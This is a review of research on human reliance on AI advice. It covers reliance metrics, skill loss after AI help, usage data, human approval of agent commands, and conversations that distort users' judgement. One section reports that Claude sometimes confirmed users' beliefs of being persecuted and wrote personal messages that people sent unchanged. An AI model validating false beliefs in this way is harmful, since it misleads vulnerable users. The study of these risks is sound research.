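To find out whether advice changed someone's mind, researchers need to know what the person thought beforehand. Schemmer and colleagues use this information in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) to measure how well people take good advice and how well they resist bad advice:

relative AI reliance = times they switched to the right answer ÷ times they were wrong at first and the AI was right

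relative self-reliance = times they kept the right answer ÷ times they were right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose four people each answer 100 questions, see an AI's answers and then decide whether to change their own. On 80 questions, each person's first answer and the AI's answer are both right. On another 10, only the AI's answer is right, and on the last 10, only the person's first answer is.

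| | Final answers that match the AI's | Good advice taken | Bad advice resisted | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 98 |
| Ben | 90 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 90 |
| Carla, who always follows | 100 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 90 |
| Dev, who never changes his answer | 80 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 90 |

Ana and Ben end up agreeing with the AI equally often, but Ana can tell good advice from bad, while Ben does no better than chance. An overall follow rate doesn't show this difference, and it also includes the 80 questions on which nobody needed the advice. Ben, Carla and Dev get the same number right, so accuracy alone would not show that Carla accepts too much advice and Dev too little.

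The overall rate at which people follow an AI's answers is also hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the AI is. If people always followed 93% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, as in Shaw and Nave's Study 1, they would follow 86% of all answers from a chatbot that was right half the time and 92% from one that was right 95% of the time. They would accept far fewer wrong answers from the more accurate chatbot, even though the higher overall rate would look like more overreliance.

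In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples took more good advice but resisted less bad advice. A score that combines the two measures can hide such differences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, so they had not become better at spotting mistakes.

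Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave out cases where the person and the AI are both wrong at first. Many people who "surrendered" on Shaw and Nave's puzzles may have been in this position, with the chatbot's wrong answer already in mind. Asking for a first answer would have identified them, but it would also have made everyone think before seeing the chatbot's reply. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer before showing the AI's.

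How well people tell good advice from bad also depends on the AI. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people answered questions, then revised their answers with help from an AI that stated its confidence. One version of the AI was right 66% of the time, but its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. People who used it got 67% of their final answers right. Another version was right equally often but was almost always more confident when it was right, and people who used it got 78% right. People also got 78% right with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but whose confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones just as well.

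Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, recorded first answers in an experiment with 342 Chinese undergraduates. Those who then consulted ChatGPT, running on the newer GPT-5.4, accepted 62.4% of its wrong answers but still got 72.4% of the tasks right, compared with 65.8% for those working alone. These figures are hard to reconcile with Ren's report that the final answers matched ChatGPT's on only 59% of tasks. At that match rate, students who accepted so many wrong answers could have got at most about 51% of the tasks right. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often people accept wrong answers.

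### Saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI makes people less likely to decline to answer when they are unsure. They point out that following AI advice is usually rational, so it is hard to tell harmful deference from a sensible division of labour. They tried to avoid this problem by choosing questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

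The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. In the first experiment, they did so on 36% of the questions without an AI and on 6% when they could ask one. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

In later experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 3, which had 843 participants, a reminder of these terms appeared with every question.

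| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no pay | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, pay | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no pay | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, pay | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under these terms, people without AI would lose about half a cent per question on average, while people with AI would lose about 6 cents. Pay made people with AI a little more careful. They asked about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and got more right, but they still said "I don't know" far less than people without AI. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of pay on saying "I don't know", but found no evidence of this.

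The effect occurred even when people did not ask for the AI's answer. In Study 4, the answer appeared automatically, and people who saw it said "I don't know" on 1% of the questions without pay and 7% with pay. People without AI said it on 35% of the questions without pay and 39% with pay.

Without pay, people in Study 3 got 28% of the questions right on their own but only 11% with AI, so some must have accepted the AI's answer in place of one they knew or could have guessed.

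Whether it was sensible to follow the chatbot's advice depends on what people had reason to believe about it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot have been sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but people who didn't remember the film had little reason to suspect that these answers were worse than a chatbot's usual ones. When the researchers tried some leading models, including GPT-5.5, the models often answered five of the six questions correctly.

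Under the payment terms, answering is better than saying "I don't know" whenever a person thinks they are more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for those without it. If those ratings reflect how likely they thought they were to be right, it made sense for people with AI to answer, and their mistake was believing the AI.

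People with money at stake asked the AI less and answered more questions correctly, even though they had learned nothing new about its accuracy. This suggests that misplaced belief in the AI is not the whole explanation. Some of those with no money at stake were probably accepting answers they could have rejected with a little more thought.

### Overestimating one's own score

People who accept an AI's answers may also misjudge how well they did. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Those in the AI groups had to send ChatGPT at least one prompt per problem. In the second of two experiments, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone, and the researchers promised them a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores.

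| | Working alone | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Own estimate | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |

In the second experiment in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people working alone overestimated their scores by just as much as people using AI, although the title suggests that AI causes the overestimate. All 246 participants in the first experiment used ChatGPT, and the researchers found more overestimation among them than in an earlier sample of people without AI. The second experiment is better evidence because both groups took the test under the same conditions. It suggests that AI improved people's scores without making them better at estimating those scores.

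People in the first experiment also overestimated ChatGPT. They thought it would have solved nearly 18 of the problems alone, but it averaged 13.65. They thought they had scored 16.5 with its help, but they scored 13.0. Overestimating ChatGPT could therefore explain much of why they overestimated their own scores, especially as 59% of them said they mostly pasted in the problems and trusted the replies. Those who did so scored about as well as the group as a whole, so copying was not obviously a bad strategy.

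People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21. People were also almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, averaging 77 out of 100 when they were wrong and 82 when they were right. Someone who rechecked only the answers they felt unsure about would have missed many of the wrong ones.

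## Experiments on later effort and skill

Someone who hands a task to an AI may get it done well today but be less able to do the next one alone. The experiments on asking and accepting did not measure S, the value of practice in the cost-benefit formula, because they ended soon after participants gave their answers.

S is easy to neglect because each delegation can look right on its own. Suppose a trainee bookkeeper checks one set of accounts a week. It takes her 10 minutes with an AI and 30 minutes alone, but after ten weeks of practice alone she would need only 5. In each of those ten weeks, the AI would save her 20 minutes. Yet over 50 weeks both methods take 500 minutes, and after that, working alone takes less time in total.

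Delegating may also make people less willing to work alone. Someone used to instant answers may start to find ordinary problems slow and tiring, which raises c(self) and makes the next delegation more attractive. To test for both effects, researchers let some people use AI, take it away, and then compare them with people who never had it.

### Fractions and reading without the AI

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half of them could use GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did the last three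 problems alone. People could skip any problem, and everyone earned $2.60 regardless of how many they got right.

People who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. Those who had used the AI also skipped more of these problems.

But the researchers point out a flaw in how they removed people who could not do fractions. They left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the test removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. If none of those people could have solved any of the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55% with them included. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that the exclusions alone could have produced the gap.

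The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers left out those who solved none of them. Together with the attention check, this removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the group without AI. People without AI also had a sidebar, which showed worked examples and disappeared at the same point as the AI sidebar.

| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
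|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: fractions** | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| **Experiment 2: fractions** | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| **Experiment 3: reading** | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or one fewer right answer for every five or six people. That gap was still statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the difference in skipping no longer was. The better of the two fraction experiments is therefore only weak evidence that AI makes people give up.

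Even the 6 points may not all come from lost skill. The researchers encouraged only the people without AI to use pen and paper and take their time. One of the last three problems also repeated an earlier one, so people who had worked it out themselves may have remembered the answer.

In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions like those in an American college admission test. One group used AI for the first five questions and the other did not, and then both answered three more without it. The AI group did worse on the last three and skipped more of them. Any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip. Reduced effort is a more likely explanation than lost practice, because five questions are too few to improve anyone's reading much. Skipping accounts for a little under half of the 13-point gap between the groups, if people would have done as well on the questions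 they skipped as on the others.

A commenter on Glessmer (2026), *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, objects that people paid a flat amount had good reason to finish quickly and little reason to think hard, especially after suddenly losing an AI they had been encouraged to use. Pay alone cannot explain a difference between groups that earned the same. But one group had seen how quickly they could finish with the AI, and skipping problems may have been the closest substitute once it was gone. The same people might have persisted with a problem they cared about.

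Liu and colleagues suggest two ways in which AI could reduce persistence. People may come to expect problems to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than before. They may also miss the chance to find out what they can do alone, which would make their estimate of p(self) less accurate. The researchers did not test either explanation. The first could help explain why people in the Stanford team's third study kept using the chatbot once they had started.

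### Asking for answers or for hints

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group said how they had used it.

| | Share of the AI group | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainly asked for answers** | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| **Asked for hints or clarification** | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| **Did not use the AI** | 12% | 89% | 7% |

People without access to AI solved 77%, so the loss seems limited to those who asked for answers. If so, they lost an average of about 10 points, because they made up 61% of the group and the average loss across the whole group was 6 points.

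These figures do not show that asking for answers caused the loss, because people chose how to use the AI. People who had the AI and ignored it solved 89%, 12 points more than people who never had it, though neither group got help from an AI. Those who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start, and those who asked for answers may have been less so. The groups scored about the same on three easy problems at the start, but such a short test can miss differences in ability and is a poor measure of determination.

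A better test is to decide at random who gets answers and who gets hints. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did roughly this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In the autumn of 2023, KQED reports, teachers reviewed a mathematics lesson with each class. The students then practised with GPT Base, GPT Tutor or no AI, depending on their classroom's random assignment. GPT Base worked much like ChatGPT. GPT Tutor used the same model but drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Everyone then took a test without AI. The students went through this cycle four times, in 90-minute sessions.

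An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, compares both AI groups with the students who had none.

| | During practice | In the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT Base** | 48% better | 17% worse |
| **GPT Tutor** | 127% better | About the same |

A student who would have scored 60 in the test after practising without AI would score about 50 after practising with GPT Base. Bastani and colleagues think students used it as a "crutch" during practice.

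The students did not notice the loss. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the test. Both groups had just done well in practice, which was poor evidence of what they could do alone. Someone who judges S by how well practice went will tend to underestimate it, and so will delegate too much.

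The GPT Tutor result is good evidence that AI help need not reduce learning. It is weaker evidence that hints are the reason, because the tutor also had the teachers' material. Students who used it did more than twice as well during practice as those with only their usual books and notes, but ended up knowing about the same amount.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Adults also have to learn at work, often under time pressure. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 experienced programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions to both tasks. Both groups had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

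The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's own summary gives a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group did not finish reliably faster (p = 0.39), partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the AI. At least one person took six minutes to write a single question.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

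| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
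| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The first and last groups both let the AI write the code, but the last group then asked how it worked. This is the most hopeful pattern in the study, but the last group had only two people. The seven people who asked only about concepts are better evidence, and they scored about as well as the people without AI. As in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

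Typing the AI's code out by hand took longer than pasting it but did not lead to higher quiz scores. Extra time therefore seems to help only if people spend it thinking about the problem.

People without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for people with AI) and had to fix them unaided. Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The largest gap between the groups in the quiz was on debugging, or finding out why code does not work. A programmer who has delegated that practice gets less from checking the next answer, so the gap affects the decision to accept an answer as well as the decision to ask.

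Shen and Tamkin also had trouble stopping participants from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to make sure people complied. Liu and colleagues' participants also worked online, so some in either group may have used AI when asked not to.

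### Working alone before asking

How often someone asks for help is a poor measure of how much of the work they do themselves. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They analysed results from 124 American graduates who solved puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone for about 8 minutes, did more puzzles for 20 minutes, and then worked alone again. During the 20 minutes, two of the three groups could click for help, which revealed the correct position of one object. The "AI" was a simulation that never made a mistake, and participants could not talk to it.

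Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents. A request for one object's position cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. Knowing where five objects go reveals the whole solution, since only one place is left for the sixth. Someone who bought five positions would keep 0.5 points at the lower price but only 0.1 at the higher one.

People made 6.67 requests on average at the lower price and 3.33 at the higher one, but individuals varied so much that this is only weak evidence that price affected requests. The researchers report p < 0.10 on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.14. About 40% of people who could ask for help never did.

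In the final round, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had cheap help earlier took longer, averaging 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those who had expensive help and 92 for those who had none. Because Wu and colleagues assigned the prices at random, this is some evidence that cheap help slowed people's learning. Their measure of overall improvement, which combines speed and accuracy, shows the same pattern less clearly (again p < 0.10 on a one-sided test).

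The researchers measured independent effort with what they call solo share, the fraction of time on each puzzle that a person works before first asking for help. If two people each spend 100 seconds on a puzzle and ask for help once, one after 10 seconds and the other after 80, their solo shares are 10% and 80%, even though both made the same number of requests.

The share of time people spent working alone predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests they made did not. For an otherwise average person, one more minute of independent work during the 20 minutes was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final round. This fits the idea that people learn from trying first, even if they later ask for help.

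The finding is fragile, however. The estimated effect of solo share was 0.125, with a plausible range from 0.002 to 0.246, so it could be close to zero. The estimate for requests was almost zero, but its range included harm nearly as large as the estimated benefit of solo share. Everyone who never asked had a solo share of 100%, so the measure partly reflects whether people used the help at all. People also chose when to ask, so those who kept trying may have been faster learners anyway.

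### Letting learners choose when to get help

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested more directly whether people time their own requests well. They ran a 12-week training programme for 216 chess club members who wanted to improve and practised at home against a computer. According to Glessmer, participants had already trained for at least a year, about half were 18 or younger, and they could earn bonuses of up to $150.

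The project's web page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes the two versions of the program. Both alerted players when a position contained an important opportunity, without giving away the move. After the player moved, both confirmed the best move or explained what the player had missed. One randomly chosen group could also press a button at any time to see the best move.

Players who could press a button for AI help improved by 30%, while those without the button improved by 64%, Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Players with the button did better in training games but worse in tests without help. If they had pressed it only when it helped them learn, or never pressed it, they should have improved at least as much as the other players. They pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. By then,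 they were asking for the best move every three or four moves, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

The harm to learning came from asking about positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Asking about very easy positions, or ones far too hard, made little difference. For short tasks, asking about the harder ones was a reasonable way to save time, but for someone trying to improve, some of them are worth doing without help. Players chose which positions to ask about, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the two groups.

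Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. Many said using it made training less rewarding and left them feeling they had achieved less. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would reduce a 64% gain to about 49%. On that rough assumption, playing fewer games explains less than half of the gap, and the rest comes from learning less in each game.

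These players seem to have understood what they were giving up, unlike people who expect a chatbot to save more time than it does. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked what training they would choose in future, 40% of players with the button picked a version with no tips, more than chose any other option. But they said these things after the training, and they may not have seen the problem as clearly during a game.

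*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) offers a model that could explain why someone would want the button removed. Normally, an extra option cannot make a person worse off, because they can ignore it. But if the option is tempting and resisting it takes effort, having it can make them worse off even if they never use it. A player who knows they will give in may also sensibly prefer not to have the choice, which the simple cost-benefit formula does not capture. The model also allows for the opposite result, in which AI leads people to build more skill.

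Having the button reduced learning less for more motivated players, meaning those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but even the most motivated learned less with it than without it. Stronger players lost as much learning as weaker ones.

Players without the button never saw the best move before choosing their own, so the two groups differed in the kind and amount of help they got as well as in who controlled it. The experiment therefore does not show that a computer is better than a learner at timing the same help. Isolating the effect of timing would have required a third group that received as many revealed moves as the players with the button, but at moments chosen by the program.

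Some players may also have pressed the button for reasons unrelated to learning. The program had a leaderboard that ranked players partly on performance, and the button helped them play better in training. A player who cared more about playing well now than later would have been using it sensibly. Glessmer notes that players with the button also improved more than club members who did not take part in the program. People who sign up for extra training may improve faster anyway, but the program probably still helped players who had the button.

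### How long the losses last

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after about 15 minutes, so their results don't show whether the losses would have lasted until the next day. Shen and Tamkin's whole study took about an hour. The chess experiment provides stronger evidence of a lasting effect, because the gap remained when the researchers retested players weeks after the training ended. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests*, describes another experiment, in which university students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less than those who had used traditional methods. The paper itself, *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, reports that the students took a surprise test 45 days later.

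Many skills take years to build, but none of these studies followed people for that long. Usage records cover longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) links AI to less study time on mathematics problems, using data that spans ten years.

Not every experiment finds a loss. *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* (2026) reports a small trial in which students prepared one case with a chatbot built around their course and another with their usual materials. They did better in discussions of the case they had prepared with the chatbot, averaging 14.9 out of 16 compared with 13.7. On a later memory test, they scored 1.7 out of 2 for the chatbot case and 1.5 for the other. A two-point test cannot detect small losses, but these results do not suggest a large one. Like GPT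 Tutor, this chatbot was made for a course, whereas Liu and colleagues gave people an AI that would give them any answer immediately.

The researchers also chose tasks in which practice matters. Students were learning mathematics, programmers were using a library for the first time, and chess players had joined a programme to improve. The results are weak evidence about an adult who has a chatbot add up three receipts, or a programmer who will never need Trio again. Having the AI write all the code was the quickest method in Shen and Tamkin's study, and it may well have been the best for such a programmer.

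Most of these studies measured what people could do when the AI was gone, not whether they would choose to ask it again. A trial in the AEA RCT Registry (2025) is designed to measure something closer to that choice. Participants do some tasks with or without an AI adviser, then choose between basic tasks and longer or harder ones at different rates of pay. The researchers can work out how much they would have to pay people to take on the harder work, and whether access to AI changes that amount.

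People can usually still use the AI at work, so losing a skill need not lower the quality of their work. But they may need that skill to learn another, as Liu and colleagues point out about fractions. Few adults need to divide fractions without help, but a child who never learns how will struggle with algebra.

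## Usage records and documented failures

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the tasks, and people lost little by doing them badly. Usage records show what people choose to bring to a chatbot, often when the answer has consequences. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that tax conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Records can also cover millions of conversations, so researchers can find events too rare to appear in an experiment.

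Usage records leave out the tasks people did without the chatbot, so they can't show what share of their work people delegate or how often they should have asked and didn't. A record usually ends when the answer appears. Someone who asks for the total of three receipts and closes the window may have copied the answer, checked it or ignored it. Records also don't show how quickly or how well the person would have done the task alone, which a researcher would need to know before calling the request overreliance.

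### What people hand over

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 study of more than a million conversations, three quarters of which were about practical guidance, information or writing. The researchers also sorted messages by purpose. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 49% were "asking" for information or advice, 40% were "doing" (having ChatGPT perform a task), and 11% were "expressing". Among messages about work, 56% were "doing".

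The 40% does not measure delegation. Someone who asks ChatGPT what day it will be in two days has delegated some thinking, but the message would presumably count as "asking". Much of the "doing" may also be work that people could not have done alone.

Anthropic sorts conversations by what the person gets from them. In the June report, the most common results were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Among conversations about coursework, 21% produced a document or report and another 6% produced an academic paper. The value of practice, S in the cost-benefit formula, is likely to be high in these cases. The figures don't measure how much of the thinking the students had done before they asked.

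### Delegating a whole task or working together

Anthropic also sorts conversations by how the person and Claude divide the work. It uses five types, which it groups into "automation" and "augmentation".

| Type | What the person does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, such as translating a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for changes to the result | Automation |
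| Task iteration | Develops the work with Claude over several turns | Augmentation |
| Validation | Has Claude check work they have done | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |

Automation is close to full delegation, but the line between automation and augmentation is not always clear. Asking for an email and then for a more casual version is a feedback loop, which counts as automation, but a few more detailed requests might make it task iteration, which counts as augmentation. Augmentation can also include reflexive delegation, as when a person asks for an explanation they could have worked out in a moment.

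In the September 2025 report, automation was slightly more common than augmentation in chat, at about 49% of conversations versus 47%. Anthropic found that by November augmentation had risen to 52% and automation had fallen to 45%. The trade news site PPC Land puts augmentation at 53% in February 2026.

On these figures, people were delegating whole tasks slightly less often, but some of the work most suited to delegation was moving out of chat. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding tasks shifting to the company's API, which other software uses to send requests to Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business use of the API as automation, compared with about half of chat.

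The automated share of API use then fell sharply by February 2026, but the drop may reflect how use is measured more than how people behave. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, breaks a job into many small requests, and the sorting system labels each one separately. A programmer who hands over an entire job can therefore appear in the data as dozens of small exchanges.

The June report avoids some of this difficulty by comparing similar work in different products. An AI model rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code conversations averaged 0.37 points higher than those in chat and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more on the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork and one human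 prompt in Claude Code.

The difference was still 0.26 points among conversations that used the same class of model, so a more capable model does not explain all of it. The product may encourage people to hand over more, as the habit account predicts. But people may open Claude Code because they want a finished post without further discussion. A single prompt can also contain a page of careful instructions.

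In the March report, chat users who had signed up at least six months earlier gave Claude fewer whole tasks and worked with it more. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task. People may learn through practice when to delegate and when to stay involved, or those who got poor results may have stopped using Claude and so be missing from the data. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so a plausible wrong answer might have counted as a success.

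### Supervising agents

With agents, AI systems that take actions such as running code or sending messages, people seem to delegate more as they gain experience. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%.

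Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each step beforehand, while experienced users watch and step in.

That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may occur because beginners can stop a bad action by refusing permission, while people who have switched off approvals have to interrupt. Interruptions also don't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. By Claude's own classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow or doing too much. In another 14%, people took the work back because they had enough help to go on alone or wanted to do the next step themselves, so people sometimes reconsider what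 to delegate after an agent has started.

On the API, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks, but in only 67% in the most complex. Mistakes in complex work may do more harm, which is a reason to check it, but approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

Approval can become a formality even when people keep it switched on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work, so they were not approving everything. A plan is also easier to object to, since someone can reject even a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

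A 97% approval rate could be sensible. Suppose one command in 10,000 would do damage that takes ten hours to repair, and a careful check always catches it. Each check then saves an average of 36,000 ÷ 10,000 = 3.6 seconds, so a five-second check takes more time than it saves. If the command would destroy 160 hours of work, each check saves almost a minute. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell which kind of command people were approving.

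In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, they were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other permission requests.

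The decline looks like a habit forming, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check. Even so, the low refusal rate is hard to attribute to reasonable judgement about each command, because the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious to anyone who read them.

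People who delegate a lot may no longer be able to read everything their AI agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read all their agents' output. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. They do better to choose which outputs to check, since checking all of them would use up much of the time that delegation saves.

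### Conversations that distort judgement

Most of these records concern practical work, where people may eventually notice a wrong answer. People also ask chatbots about relationships, beliefs and personal decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could leave people less able to judge and act for themselves. This potential takes three forms: a conversation may lead someone to believe something false about the world, adopt a value judgement that is not really theirs, or act against their own values.

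Researchers examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. AI models read and rated the conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed a person's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, Claude wrote entire personal messages that people seemed to send unchanged, delegating both the wording and the judgement about what to say.

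Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Software development made up about 40% of conversations and carried minimal risk. The risk was concentrated in less common personal topics. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the person was severely vulnerable, and these conversations tended to have greater disempowerment potential.

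Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Because such conversations are rare, they are hard to count accurately. If the AI rater wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, about 50,000 of those 76,000 would be mistakes. The estimate also covers potential harm, and the researchers found clear signs of actual harm less often, although people who act on bad advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

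People tended to rate conversations more favourably when the potential for disempowerment was greater. Ratings were lower than usual when people appeared to have acted on Claude's judgement or wording, but remained favourable when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Only some users rate conversations, and they may differ from the rest. Still, the pattern suggests that satisfaction is a poor sign of appropriate reliance, particularly when the person has come to believe an error.

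### Ten years of mathematics problems

Schoolwork offers a better chance to see what happens after people delegate, because students later take tests. Asking students whether they used AI is unreliable. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it. Their paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, instead uses 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics programme owned by the publisher McGraw Hill. The records run from 2015 to 2025 and cover fifth grade (about age ten) to college algebra.

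The researchers compared word problems, which a student can copy into a chatbot within seconds, with problems that require reading a graph and adjusting it on the screen, which are harder to hand over. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, older students became much faster at the word problems, while time on the graph problems stayed stable. If students in general had become quicker, or McGraw Hill had changed the programme, the time for both kinds should have fallen.

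| Students | Change in time on word problems by the third quarter of 2025, relative to graph problems |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | No reliable change |
| Middle school | 9% less |
| High school | 31% less |
| College | 27% less |

At the college rate, a word problem that would once have taken ten minutes took a little over seven. These figures come from the end of a line that the researchers fitted to a gradual decline. When they instead estimated one average change for the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the drop was about 10% for college students and 14% for high-school students. Before 2023, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems, so the decline did not continue an earlier trend.

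The age pattern fits AI use, because older students do more work unsupervised and have easier access to chatbots. The records also fit the cost-benefit formula, which predicts that students will delegate a word problem they can copy more readily than a problem they have to describe. But early versions of ChatGPT could read only text and were also more likely to solve word problems, so the records can't be used to separate the effect of less effort from the effect of a better chance of a right answer.

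The researchers then examined a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to assign students to mathematics courses. Time spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by about 12% among unsupervised students but did not change among supervised ones. If students had become better at word problems, they should have been faster under supervision too. This is strong evidence that the unsupervised students were getting outside help, and after late 2022 a chatbot is the obvious source.

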